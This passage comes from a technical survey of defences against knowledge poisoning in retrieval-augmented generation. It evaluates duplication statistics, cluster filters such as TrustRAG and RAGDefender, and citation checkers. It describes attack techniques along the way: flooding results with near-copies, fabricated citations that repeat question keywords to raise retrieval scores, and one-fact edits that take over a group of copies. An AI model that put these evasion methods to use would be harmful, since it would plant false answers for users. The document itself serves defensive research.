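A citation also adds words to a chunk, which can change whether the system retrieves it, sometimes to the attacker's disadvantage. On MS-MARCO and Natural Questions, the retriever found AuthChain's authority text, when used alone, for about two thirds of the questions, compared with roughly nine in ten for the evidence chain.

Once retrieved, however, the authority text did better than the evidence chain. Assuming the attack never succeeds without retrieval, the authority text succeeded about 85% of the time when it was among the five retrieved documents on either collection, and the evidence chain about 65%. These rates may overstate how effective the authority text is, because it may have been retrieved mainly for questions with the weakest clean passages.

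Combining the two parts removed the retrieval problem. This fits Xian and colleagues' finding that appending text to a passage hardly changed its dot product under Contriever.

In keyword search, a citation's effect on a chunk's score depends on the words in the reference. Under the settings used earlier, a chunk of average length that contains one word of the question once gets a BM25 score of 1.00 for that word. Adding a reference that makes the chunk 60% longer without repeating the word lowers the score to 0.80. If a reference of the same length contains the word once, in the title of the cited work, the score rises to 1.18. Since an invented work can have any title, a fabricated citation can repeat keywords from the question, and a detector that ignores reference text would miss the repetition.

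When a long document lists its references at the end, chunking may separate them from the claims they are meant to support. The model may then receive a false claim with only a citation number, because the system did not retrieve the chunk that names the supposed source.

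## Which duplication statistics can reveal flooding?

Duplication statistics that compare chunks with one another can reveal flooding, because flooding puts near-copies in the same results as separate chunks. A statistic that measures repetition inside one chunk can miss flooding completely, since each near-copy may state the false claim only once. Honest documents also copy from one another, so a high value on either kind of statistic does not prove that a claim is false or that an attack took place, but it gives a defender a reason to check where the copies came from.

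### Repetition inside a chunk

The simplest statistic is the duplicate-sentence share:

1 − (distinct sentences / all sentences).

If one sentence occurs six times in a chunk of ten and the other four occur once each, the chunk has five distinct sentences, and its share of repeated sentences is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. This statistic detects sentences pasted word for word, but changing one word in a copy makes it count as a new sentence. If each of the six copies ended in a different word, the share would fall to zero.

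The repeated n-gram share is harder to upset. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the formula is the same with n-grams in place of sentences:

1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams).

Suppose that the ten sentences have ten words each, that the six copies come first, and that no other run of five words recurs. The chunk has 96 five-word runs, of which 50 are distinct and 46 are repeats, so the share of repeats is 0.48. If each copy ends in a different word, the share is still 0.26. Using shorter runs makes it possible to detect more heavily edited copies, but it also counts repeats of ordinary phrases such as "as a result of".

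A third statistic, the compression ratio, divides the size of the text by its size after compression. Programs such as gzip replace a string that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence, so repetitive text has a higher ratio. The ratio reflects repeated fragments of any length, so nobody has to choose a value of n. The ratio is hard to interpret for short chunks, though, because they contain little earlier text to point back to. Ordinary prose also tends to compress better as it gets longer, so chunks should be of similar length for a fair comparison.

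Search engine researchers worked on these ideas in the 2000s to detect web spam. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues used the compression ratio as one of several signs of keyword stuffing. They judged 70% of the sampled pages with a ratio of at least 4 to be spam.

A year earlier, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork had studied phrases repeated across web pages in *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*. They had found many German spam pages that software had assembled from a stock of grammatical sentences. They then searched two collections, of 151 million and 96 million pages, and found more large-scale copying. A page built this way can be free of internal repetition, so the copying can be detected only by comparing pages. Near-copies in a knowledge base can likewise be detected only by comparing documents.

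### TriShieldRAG's repetition check

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, describe a defence with three layers, the first of which screens documents one at a time. Part of that screening is a repetition score,

p = min[1, 0.6 × (1 − ω) + 2 × max(0, ε − 0.12)],

where ω is the number of distinct words divided by the number of all words, and ε is the share of the most frequent word. The first term rises as the vocabulary gets narrower. The second adds a penalty only when a single word makes up more than 12% of the document. The system blocks a document if this score, or another of the layer's scores, reaches 0.5.

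The ten-sentence chunk would pass this check even though one sentence makes up 60% of its text. If the only repeated words come from the six copies, ω is 0.5 and ε is 0.06, so the score is 0.30. Without the second term, the score reaches 0.5 only when at most one word in six is distinct. A chunk made up of ten copies of the sentence would score 0.54. A full-length novel would also reach 0.5, because common words keep recurring, so the check suits short chunks better than whole documents.

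PoisonedRAG's texts scored 0.500 on the layer as a whole, exactly the weight that Mohanty and colleagues give a document for containing the target question word for word. The repetition score therefore did not block them, which is unsurprising because these short texts contain little repetition.

### What FilterRAG counts

The main statistic in FilterRAG looks like a measure of repetition but has a different purpose. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call it Freq-Density. A small language model first answers the question from one retrieved chunk. The filter then counts every occurrence in the chunk of a word that resembles a word in the question or in that answer, and calculates

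Freq-Density = occurrences of matching words / distinct words in the chunk.

By default, two words match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.6, and the filter removes any chunk that scores 0.2 or more. The reasoning is that attackers pack their texts with words from the question and from the answer they want.

Repetition affects this number only indirectly. A chunk with 8 matching occurrences and 70 distinct words scores 8/70, or 0.11, and passes. If the whole chunk appears twice, the matches double but the distinct words stay the same, so it scores 0.23 and the filter removes it. Repeating a sentence that contains no matching words does not change the score. A short, accurate answer with 5 matches and 20 distinct words scores 0.25 even if it repeats no sentences.

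FilterRAG also scores each chunk separately, so each of five near-copies gets much the same score as it would alone. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, feeds Freq-Density and three other features into a trained classifier, but those features also describe one chunk at a time. The "text similarity" filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a similarly misleading name, because it compares each chunk only with the question and not with the other chunks.

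### Comparing the wording of chunks

Exact hashing needs the least computation of any way to compare chunks. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint, and identical texts always get the same one, so software can find exact copies by looking up each new fingerprint in a list. A single extra space changes the fingerprint, but most systems can reduce this problem by first converting the text to lower case and standardising its spaces and characters. That step matters for disguised text such as Dark Sourcery's phone numbers. Hashing finds no duplicates among PoisonedRAG's texts, which all differ in wording.

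To find partial copies, software can break each chunk into overlapping runs of words, known as shingles, and compare the two sets. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that the chunks share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two 30-word chunks that differ in one word near the middle each have 28 three-word shingles and share 25 of them, so J is 25/31, or 0.81. With five-word shingles, J falls to 21/31, or 0.68. A cut-off for J is therefore meaningful only for a given shingle length.

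Jaccard similarity also misses a short text inside a long one. If a 200-word page includes the 30-word chunk, all 28 of the chunk's shingles appear in the page, but J is only 28/198, or 0.14. For such cases, Andrei Broder, who developed this method for web pages in the 1990s, used containment, which divides the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter text. Here, containment is 1.

Comparing every pair of chunks soon becomes impractical. MS-MARCO's 8.8 million texts form about 39 trillion pairs. MinHash, which also comes from Broder's work, avoids most of these comparisons in four steps:

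1. It applies a hash function to every shingle in a chunk and keeps only the smallest result. The probability that two chunks have the same smallest result is equal to their Jaccard similarity.
2. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, so that each chunk has a signature of 100 numbers.
3. It divides the signature into bands, for example 20 bands of 5 numbers (or "rows").
4. It compares two chunks in full only if all the numbers in at least one band match.

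With b bands of r rows, a pair with similarity J gets through to the full comparison with probability

1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

For a pair with a similarity of 0.8 and 20 bands of 5 rows, any given band matches with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The probability that no band matches is 0.672²⁰ = 0.0004, so the method detects the pair with probability 0.9996. The table compares this with a stricter arrangement of the same 100 numbers.

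| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 rows | 10 bands of 10 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |

Using more rows per band reduces unnecessary comparisons but misses more copies. The first arrangement reliably finds lightly edited copies and takes little enough computation to use on a large index. It would miss most paraphrased pairs, because they share few shingles.

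### Embedding similarity and paraphrases

Paraphrases usually have similar embeddings even when they share few phrases. A RAG system with a dense retriever already stores an embedding for every chunk, so it can search for each chunk's nearest neighbours without a new model. The duplicate filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested uses exact hashing to find identical texts and cosine similarity to find near-copies.

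Embeddings mainly reflect what a text is about, so two chunks that contradict each other can have very similar embeddings. Mohanty and colleagues cite an experiment on another system in which the old and new versions of a document had a cosine similarity above 0.999 after one figure was changed. A filter that deletes one of every such pair might delete the accurate version.

No single similarity cut-off works for every system, because different encoders produce scores in different ranges. Passages that answer the same question also resemble one another more than passages picked at random, so a defender would have to set the cut-off using clean passages that the system retrieves together for real questions.

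### TrustRAG's first stage

Two defences apply these statistics to the retrieved passages and treat close similarity among them as a sign of poisoning. The reasoning is that an attacker's passages for one question usually come from the same instructions and support the same answer, while clean passages come from different writers.

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, start by dividing the passages' embeddings into two groups with k-means clustering. The method places two centres among the embeddings, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The filter then checks how similar the passages within a group are, using a cut-off of 0.85 for cosine similarity. (Kumar and Sahaym list it as 0.88.)

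K-means always produces two groups, even if every passage is clean, so a filter that used similarity alone could throw away good text. A second test therefore measures shared wording with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has ℓ words and the texts have m and n words, the balanced form of the score is 2ℓ / (m + n). TrustRAG's cut-off is 0.25. Without this test, the filter kept only about half of the passages from clean Natural Questions results.

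ROUGE-L can give a false sentence a higher similarity score with a true sentence than with a paraphrase of itself. "Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI" and "Since 2024 Tim Cook has been chief executive of OpenAI" share six words in order, so they score 12/18, or 0.67. The first of them scores 12/16, or 0.75, against the true sentence "Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI". Whole passages contain more varied text, so ROUGE-L can still separate passages with a common origin from passages that merely concern the same subject.

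The first stage is designed to let a lone poisoned passage through. Such a passage has no copies to resemble and tends to be grouped with clean passages, so discarding its group would discard clean text too. Zhou and colleagues handle that case in a second stage, in which the language model compares the passages with its own knowledge. If every retrieved passage is poisoned, both groups may look suspicious, and the filter can remove everything.

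### RAGDefender

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, also look for passages that are unusually alike, but their filter, RAGDefender, first estimates how many poisoned passages there are. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It starts with each passage in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest clusters until two remain.
2. It picks the five most distinctive terms in the results using TF-IDF, a score that favours words that occur often in a passage but in few of the others.
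3. It counts the passages that contain at least three of those terms. If they make up more than half of the results, it takes the size of the larger cluster as the number of poisoned passages. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller one.
4. It ranks all pairs of passages by similarity. If the estimate is N, it keeps the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs, or one pair if N is 1.
5. It gives each passage the sum of the squared similarities of the pairs it belongs to (with a minus sign for any negative similarity), and removes the N highest-scoring passages.

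In the earlier example, three near-copies name Tim Cook and two clean passages name Sam Altman. Clustering should separate the two groups. If the copies share the distinctive terms, the estimate is three, and the three most similar pairs are the pairs of copies. If the copies have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, each scores 2 × 0.95² = 1.81, while the clean passages score zero. The filter therefore removes only the three copies, but it would also remove three newspaper articles that reprinted the same agency report.

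In the third step, each cluster contains at least one passage, so the estimated number of poisoned passages can never be zero or equal the total. RAGDefender therefore removes between one and four of five passages, even when all five are clean or all five are poisoned. Kim and colleagues assume that the results contain at least one clean passage, but that assumption failed for most questions when Kumar and Sahaym tested PoisonedRAG's prefixed passages.

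RAGDefender uses a different estimate for questions that need facts from several passages. It calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to the others, and counts the passages whose mean and median both exceed the overall values. Clean passages should be less similar to each other for these questions because they cover different parts of the question. The rule can't flag anything when there are only two passages, because each has the same similarity to the other. The operator also needs a way to tell which type of question a user has asked.

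### Similarity as a sign of trust

TriShieldRAG's second layer treats overlap in the opposite way. It pools the words of all the retrieved passages and calculates what share of each passage's words also occur in the others. This consistency score, c, then counts in the passage's favour:

trust = 0.45 × source rating + 0.35 × c + 0.20 × search score.

In the OpenAI example, nearly all of each copy's words also appear in the other two, so c is close to 1. If c is 0.5 for the clean passages, the copies have a 0.175 advantage in trust, and they probably have higher search scores too. Only the source rating could offset this. Mohanty and colleagues point out that the source rating had an unrealistic advantage in their experiments, because the planted documents carried a source label that marked them as poisoned.

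The team also measured what share of the results had to be poisoned before the consistency score began to favour poisoned passages. The threshold was about 21% on Natural Questions and 56% on MS-MARCO. If the score simply followed the majority, the threshold would have been 50% on both.

TrustRAG and TriShieldRAG thus draw opposite conclusions from the same overlap. Each is right in some cases. Passages can resemble one another because one person wrote or copied them all, or because several people independently described the same fact. Very similar wording suggests the first explanation, while the same answer in different wording fits either. The statistics cannot show which explanation is correct without information about where the passages came from.

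### When to run the statistics

A system can run these checks when a document arrives, periodically across the whole index, or each time a user asks a question.

Checks on arrival run once per document and can hold back suspicious text before anyone retrieves it. They need to compare the document with everything in the store, because an attacker can add copies one by one over several weeks. But users' future questions are not available at this point. Mohanty and colleagues state that their first layer makes the same decision whether it runs on arrival or on the retrieved passages. That can be true of the repetition score, but the flag for a copied question works on arrival only if the operator already has a list of likely questions.

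A scan of the whole index can find copies that entered before the checks existed, and MinHash makes this computationally practical. But the size of a group of copies doesn't reliably indicate its effect. A footer repeated on 10,000 pages may never rank high for any question, while five copies of a passage are enough to fill the top five results.

Checks at question time directly examine the places that copies have taken among the retrieved passages. They require few comparisons, with 10 pairs for five passages and 45 for ten, but add some delay to every answer. Kumar and Sahaym measured the following average times per question on a desktop processor.

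| Check on the retrieved passages | Time per question |
|---|---|
| Exact hash and cosine near-copies | 0.4 milliseconds |
| RAGDefender | 19 milliseconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 125 milliseconds |
| Contradiction check from ReliabilityRAG | 7.3 seconds |

Running times vary considerably with the set-up. Kim and colleagues report 0.77 seconds for RAGDefender on their own machine. Zhou and colleagues found that TrustRAG's first stage made a complete RAG system take 30% to 40% longer.

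An operator can combine the slow and fast checks. An offline scan gives every chunk a group number, with near-copies sharing the same number. When a question comes in, the system only has to count how many of the top-k passages belong to each group. If three of five passages belong to one group, that group's share is 60%. This share measures flooding more directly than any of the statistics above, and an operator could record it for ordinary questions to learn what is normal for that knowledge base.

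### Honest repetition

The normal amount of duplication varies widely between knowledge bases. Contracts reuse standard clauses, and hospitals and shops fill in templates. Newspapers print the same agency story, and a company may keep several versions of one manual. In a knowledge base of contracts, a rule that removes similar passages could delete the clause a user asked about.

Mohanty and colleagues found that MS-MARCO's web passages had the least varied wording of their three collections, though they had expected the most varied. In results without poison, the average consistency score was 0.66 for MS-MARCO, 0.56 for Natural Questions and 0.52 for HotpotQA. They attribute MS-MARCO's high score to short, heavily templated snippets. They also conclude that its clean passages are more alike than its poisoned ones, but they base this on a formula that had failed their own tests. The measured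 scores are better evidence, and they show that a cut-off suited to one collection may not suit another.

Overlapping chunks are a mild problem for MinHash. Two neighbouring chunks of 512 tokens with an overlap of 64 share about 7% of their combined text. With an overlap of 256 tokens, the share rises to a third, and MinHash with 20 bands of 5 rows would flag such a pair about 8% of the time. Embedding similarity could flag them more often, since neighbouring chunks usually concern the same subject. The system can exempt pairs of chunks from the same document if it also limits how many places one document can take.

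### Grouping copies by origin

*SeCon-RAG*, a paper on another filtering method, argues that existing defences often filter too aggressively and lose useful information. Grouping copies avoids much of that loss. The system keeps every copy in the store, links near-copies, and records who published each one and when it arrived. When someone asks a question, the system gives each group one place in the retrieved results and fills the other places from further down the ranking. A voting defence can then count groups instead of passages, so the three Cook copies would get one vote.

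Three newspapers that printed the same agency report would also share one vote. Wrongly grouping copies does less harm than wrongly deleting them, because readers can still see the text and an operator can separate the copies again.

Publisher names alone are not enough to identify an origin, since a system that looked only at web addresses would count the Dark Sourcery posts as many sources. Matching the text first and then looking at the publishers would group such posts together, at least where their wording is similar. But if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three may end up in one group although A and C have little in common. A system can prevent this by requiring every text in a group to resemble one central text.

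The system must also decide which copy represents the group. Choosing the highest-ranked search result is a poor method, because an attacker could copy an accurate document, change one fact, and add a question users are likely to ask at the top. The altered version would be grouped with the accurate copies, rank first and replace the original. Choosing the earliest copy, or the one from the most trusted publisher, would be safer if the system recorded the dates and publishers itself. Where copies differ on a name, number or date, the system should show both versions or send them to a person for review.

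## How well do duplication statistics work when they are tested?

Duplication statistics have had mixed results in tests. Exact hashing made no difference to attack success. A filter for near-copies caught between 1% and 66% of the poisoned passages, depending on the test set. Filters for groups of unusually similar passages caught most of the poison, but often removed clean text too. Test sets contain far more poison than a real knowledge base is likely to, which makes a filter's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice.

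### Exact hashing

Zou and colleagues tested exact hashing against their own attack, PoisonedRAG, using SHA-256, a standard hash function, to find and remove identical texts in the poisoned store. Attack success did not change by even one percentage point on any of the three collections, in either the black-box or the white-box version of the attack. GPT-4 had worded each false text differently, so no two matched.

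Hashing is just as ineffective against planted texts that tell the model to recommend a web address, if no two are identical.

Hashing whole chunks also can't detect repetition inside a chunk. A chunk that contains the same sentence ten times has one fingerprint, which matches another only if the store holds another identical chunk.

Hashing can still be useful despite these results, because scammers may be less careful than researchers and paste the same text onto many sites. Hashing would find those copies if the surrounding page text didn't end up in the same chunks.

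### Near-copies among retrieved passages

To compare several filters, Kumar and Sahaym built four stores of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each, from Wikipedia, medical abstracts, financial reports and contracts. Each store had 100 target questions, 40 of which they kept for evaluation, and five planted passages per question. Every filter received the same ten retrieved passages for each question.

The Wikipedia store used questions from Natural Questions and passages released by the PoisonedRAG team. For the other three stores, Kumar and Sahaym generated new poison from templates based on the published attack.

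The duplicate filter in this comparison flags exact copies and passages whose embeddings are very close. TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender look for suspicious groups of passages. The last column of the table shows a much simpler check, which mainly tests whether a passage contains the user's question word for word. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Test set | Duplicate filter | TrustRAG, first stage | RAGDefender | Copied-question check |
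|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67.8% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 14.9% | 4.5% / 2.5% | 0.0% / 2.5% |
| The same, without the question prefix | 98.9% / 0.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% | 17.2% / 11.7% | 88.2% / 2.3% |
| Medical | 49.6% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.4% | 0.0% / 5.5% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| Financial | 78.8% / 15.0% | 0.9% / 66.5% | 8.1% / 11.9% | 0.9% / 29.8% |
| Legal | 34.3% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 14.7% | 33.9% / 2.9% | 7.7% / 2.9% |

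On Natural Questions, the duplicate filter caught about a third of the planted passages. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question copied at the start of each passage, leaving the GPT-4 text that supports the wrong answer, the filter caught about 1%. The question makes up only about 9 of the 37 words in a typical passage, but it is identical in all five passages planted for it. Most of the filter's success therefore came from the copied question rather than from similar wording in the GPT-4 text.

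Even with the prefix, the filter left an average of about 3.4 of the five planted passages per question, alongside about five clean ones. That is probably enough for the attack to still work. Zou and colleagues found that when only five of the 50 retrieved texts were planted, the model still gave the attacker's answer to 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

The duplicate filter did better on the medical and legal stores, where it flagged no clean passages. But the poison there came from templates, which probably made its wording more uniform than GPT-4's. Kumar and Sahaym treat their results on generated poison as an upper limit on how well the filters can separate such poison from clean text.

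Among the sets with a prefix, it did worst on the financial store, where it missed 78.8% of the poison and flagged 15% of the clean passages. Financial reports tend to reuse the same phrases from year to year, which may explain the false alarms. On the same store, TrustRAG missed almost no poison but flagged two thirds of the clean passages, so a user would have lost most of the genuine evidence.

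### Why group filters catch more

TrustRAG and RAGDefender depended much less on the question prefix than the duplicate filter did. Without the prefix, TrustRAG still caught 93% of the planted passages and RAGDefender caught 83%. Even if few pairs are close enough to count as duplicates, five texts written to support one answer resemble one another more than the surrounding clean passages do, which makes the group easier to detect than any single pair.

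However, the test favors these filters because it used five planted passages for every question, and an attacker who plants only one leaves no group to find. The filters also often missed much more of the poison when its surface features changed but its false claim stayed the same.

The copied-question check caught every planted passage from Natural Questions when the prefix was present, and flagged only 2.5% of the clean passages. Without the prefix, it missed 88.2% of the planted passages. A more sophisticated filter with similar results on the first test might therefore be detecting only the copied question.

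Flooding also defeated the contradiction check from ReliabilityRAG, which keeps the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another. On Natural Questions, the check missed 93.5% of the poisoned passages and flagged 45.8% of the clean ones. About half of the retrieved passages were poisoned, which exceeds the limit in ReliabilityRAG's guarantee.

### Tests of the released code

The figures above come from Kumar and Sahaym's own versions of the filters. They also ran the code released by the TrustRAG and RAGDefender teams. For these runs they reused the pools from their count of poisoned places, with five planted and five clean passages for each of 100 questions. Each filter received either all ten passages or only the five that Contriever ranked highest. Each cell gives the result with the question prefix first, then the result without it.

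| Filter and input | Poison removed | Clean text removed | Poisoned passages left per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, all ten passages | 99.6% / 98.0% | 12.2% / 12.2% | 0.02 / 0.10 |
| TrustRAG, top five | 99.0% / 85.0% | 9.5% / 7.7% | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| RAGDefender, all ten passages | 88.4% / 83.0% | 5.2% / 7.0% | 0.58 / 0.85 |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4% / 59.6% | 23.8% / 24.6% | 1.37 / 0.97 |

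TrustRAG removed 99% of the prefixed poison from the top five, but it left the model with no passages on 84 of the 100 questions, because the planted ones had usually taken all five places.

An empty context is safer than a poisoned one, and a model may be able to answer some questions from its training, such as who runs OpenAI. But it is unlikely to know what a company's internal manual says. On questions like that, the attacker fails to plant a false answer but still prevents the system from finding the true one.

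RAGDefender fails differently because it always keeps at least one passage. It still gave the model poisoned text on the 86 questions where all five passages were planted.

The clean-text figures for the top five with the prefix are very uncertain because those results contained only about 21 clean passages across all 100 questions. RAGDefender's 23.8% is about five of those passages, with a 95% interval of 5.9% to 42.9%.

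Both filters worked better on the longer list. With all ten passages, TrustRAG removed nearly all the poison and left about 4.4 clean passages per question. This suggests that a system should retrieve more passages than it needs and filter them before cutting the list to the number the model will read. An attacker could respond by planting more copies, so the longer list helps only while it still contains clean passages.

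### How reliable the comparison is

Kumar and Sahaym's paper is a preprint. Its main comparison used 40 evaluation questions per test set and one retriever, and the stores were much smaller than the millions of texts in PoisonedRAG's experiments. The only test of a language model's answers was a secondary experiment with a very small model, so the removal rates do not show how much each filter would reduce attack success.

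Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented seven of the published defences, including the duplicate filter. The filter's test of embedding length could not flag anything, because the encoder gives every embedding the same length. A version that worked as originally intended might do better.

Mistakes in re-implementation are a real risk. In an earlier draft, their version of another defence appeared to block most clean text, which they later traced to their own calibration error. A conference also rejected an earlier version of the work, and they withdrew all of its numerical results. They disclose these problems in the new paper, which makes its figures easier to assess, but independent replication would add much more confidence.

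The results from released code are the strongest evidence on TrustRAG and RAGDefender, because both the filters and the poison came from their original authors. No equivalent test supports the figures for the duplicate filter.

### What other tests used as poison

A filter's score also depends on how researchers wrote the poison. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and found the following:

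- Eight used poison that contained the target question word for word.
- Four repeated a fragment of text between 2 and 10 times.
- One used poisoned passages that differed from the clean ones in length.
- Two used poison without any of these features.
- Six did not give enough information to tell.

The four tests that used repeated fragments include those of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. The poison in the RobustRAG tests repeated a text 5 to 10 times. The poison in the ReliabilityRAG tests repeated a generated passage 10 times for short questions and 3 times for biographies.

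Repetition like this is easy to detect. Suppose a poisoned passage is made up entirely of copies of a 30-word fragment, and no five-word run repeats within the fragment. The table shows how the passage's repeated n-gram share rises with the number of copies.

| Copies of the fragment | Five-word runs | Distinct runs | Repeated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 0% |
| 2 | 56 | 30 | 46% |
| 5 | 146 | 30 | 79% |
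| 10 | 296 | 30 | 90% |

Clean passages rarely come close to the figures for five or ten copies, so a detector could separate the two groups almost perfectly by measuring repetition. But it would miss most of PoisonedRAG's texts, which are short and contain little repetition. Its high score would reflect a test artefact, a feature of how the researchers built the test that a real attacker need not reproduce.

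This doesn't show that RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG benefited from the artefact, since neither counts repeated text. Repetition may even have made the attacks harder to resist, because some models favour repeated claims. The risk is greater for a new detector that trains on these poison sets or reports results on them, particularly if nobody checks which features it uses.

Length can have the same effect. In the evaluation of a defence called D-SCAN, the poisoned passages had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones had exactly 100. Kumar and Sahaym found that word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

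The copied question is the most common artefact in the survey. It is more realistic than others because PoisonedRAG does put the question in its texts. When another team ran that attack, the question appeared in all 500 poisoned passages and in none of 9,500 clean ones. Testing a detector only on such passages does not show that it would recognise a false claim without the question.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations also gave no false-positive rate for the cut-off that the defence would use in practice. Without that rate, a low miss rate is hard to interpret, because a filter that removes every passage also misses no poison. TrustRAG had a miss rate of 0.9% on the financial store, but it was closer to removing every passage than that rate suggests.

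### A repetition signal without a repetition attack

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, describe a detector that includes a repetition signal, but they did not test it against duplicated text. Their software, which they call an evaluation agent, checks the retrieved documents and the model's answer and then calculates a trust score,

T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P),

where F measures how well the documents support the answer, C measures how well they agree with one another, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning. All three run from 0 to 1. If P exceeds 0.70, the agent reduces T further, by up to 40%. It treats a score below 0.5 as untrustworthy.

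P combines five signals. "Suspicious repetition" is only part of one, which also includes excessive use of capital letters. The other four are suspicious phrases, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and embeddings that are far from the average of the results.

The tests used four attacks: adding a contradicting statement, adding an instruction, swapping names or numbers, and inserting misleading qualifications. None of them repeated a sentence or planted several copies of a claim, so the tests did not measure how well the repetition signal works.

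The agent's overall accuracy on a mixture of these attacks was 91%, but about 85 of the 100 samples were clean, so labeling every sample clean would have scored about 85%. The agent caught 40% of the poisoned samples, or 6 of about 15, and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. It caught every added instruction but none of the swapped names and numbers. Naming Tim Cook instead of Sam Altman as head of OpenAI is the same kind of swap.

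Flooding could also raise the trust score, T. If near-copies fill the results, they agree with one another and support the false answer, so F and C could both approach 1. If both reached 1, T would stay above 0.5 until P reached about 0.96. The embedding signal might not help either, because when three of five passages are near-copies, they pull the average towards themselves and make the two clean passages look more unusual than the copies.

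### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if poison is rare. Let π be the share of passages that are poisoned, r the share of poisoned passages that the filter catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The duplicate filter caught about 32% of the prefixed passages from Natural Questions, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The table applies those rates to three situations. The first is a scan of a million chunks, 100 of which are poisoned. The second is a single question with ten retrieved chunks, five of which are poisoned. The third is 1,000 questions with ten retrieved chunks each, when an attacker has targeted only one of the questions.

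| Situation | Chunks checked | Poisoned chunks | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the whole store | 1,000,000 | 100 | 32 | about 5,000 | 0.6% |
| One attacked question | 10 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.025 | 98% |
| 1,000 questions, one attacked | 10,000 | 5 | 1.6 | about 50 | 3% |

Checking every alarm from the full scan at one minute each would take a person about 84 hours and find 32 of the 100 poisoned chunks. On the attacked question, half of the chunks are poisoned, so the same filter's alarms are almost always correct. Published tests resemble this case. For an operator who can't tell which questions are under attack, about 31 of every 32 alarms are false.

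The 0.5% rate is uncertain because it corresponds to a single false alarm among the roughly 200 clean passages in the Natural Questions test. If the passages are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, which would mean about 130 to 27,500 false alarms in the scan of a million chunks.

A full scan would probably also have a higher false-positive rate than the test did. In the test, the filter compared each retrieved passage with nine others, but a scan would compare each chunk with the rest of the store. A clean chunk is much more likely to have a legitimate near-copy among a million chunks than among nine.

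The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with the passages it flags. If the duplicate filter ran automatically on those 1,000 questions, it would remove about 50 of nearly 10,000 clean passages, and most answers would not get worse. TrustRAG's first stage, with a false alarm rate of 14.9%, would remove about 1,500 clean passages to catch five poisoned ones.

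## How can citations inside a document be checked?

Software can check a citation by looking up the cited work, comparing its details with the reference and testing whether its text supports the claim. In tests on real papers, some tools found nearly all the faulty references, but most of these tools also flagged a quarter or more of the sound ones. Documents written in good faith now contain invented references too, so a failed check is a reason to disregard the citation but doesn't prove that someone planted the document.

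### The steps of a check

Suppose a leaflet in a hospital's knowledge base says that a drug works as well once a day as twice a day. The leaflet cites "Harlan and Voss (2019), *Once-Daily Dosing in Adults*", a reference made up for this example. The checker first extracts the reference and splits it into title, authors, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that many publishers assign to a work). The later steps can produce five verdicts.

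| Step | What the checker might find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the identifier or title in a bibliographic database | Nothing with a similar title | No such work found |
| Compare authors, title and year | The paper exists, but Voss wrote it alone in 2016 | Wrong details |
| Look for a retraction notice | The journal has withdrawn the paper | Retracted |
| Obtain the text and compare it with the claim | The trial tested only twice-daily doses | Real but unsupporting |
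| The same | The trial found no difference between the two schedules | Supported |

Wrong details need not end the check, because the checker can continue with the work it found.

*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) automates the lookup and the comparison. The software searches three large scholarly databases (Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex) and can then search the web. A language model compares the closest match with the reference and scores their agreement from 0 to 10. Two cut-offs turn the score into one of three labels: an exact match, a real work with some wrong details, or no matching work. Because the model is given both records, the check does not rely on its memory of whether the work exists.

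Comparing every field matters because an invented reference can include a real identifier or a real author. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), only 66 of the 100 fabricated citations that Ansari studied were total fabrications, but all 100 had several wrong fields.

### How often the tools are wrong

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 hand-checked references. Of these, 33 had problems, ranging from wrong details to works that could not be found. *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set from real papers, with 467 faulty references and 2,889 sound ones. The miss rate below is the share of faulty references that a tool accepted, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound ones that it flagged.

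| Tool | Test | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 3% | 51% |
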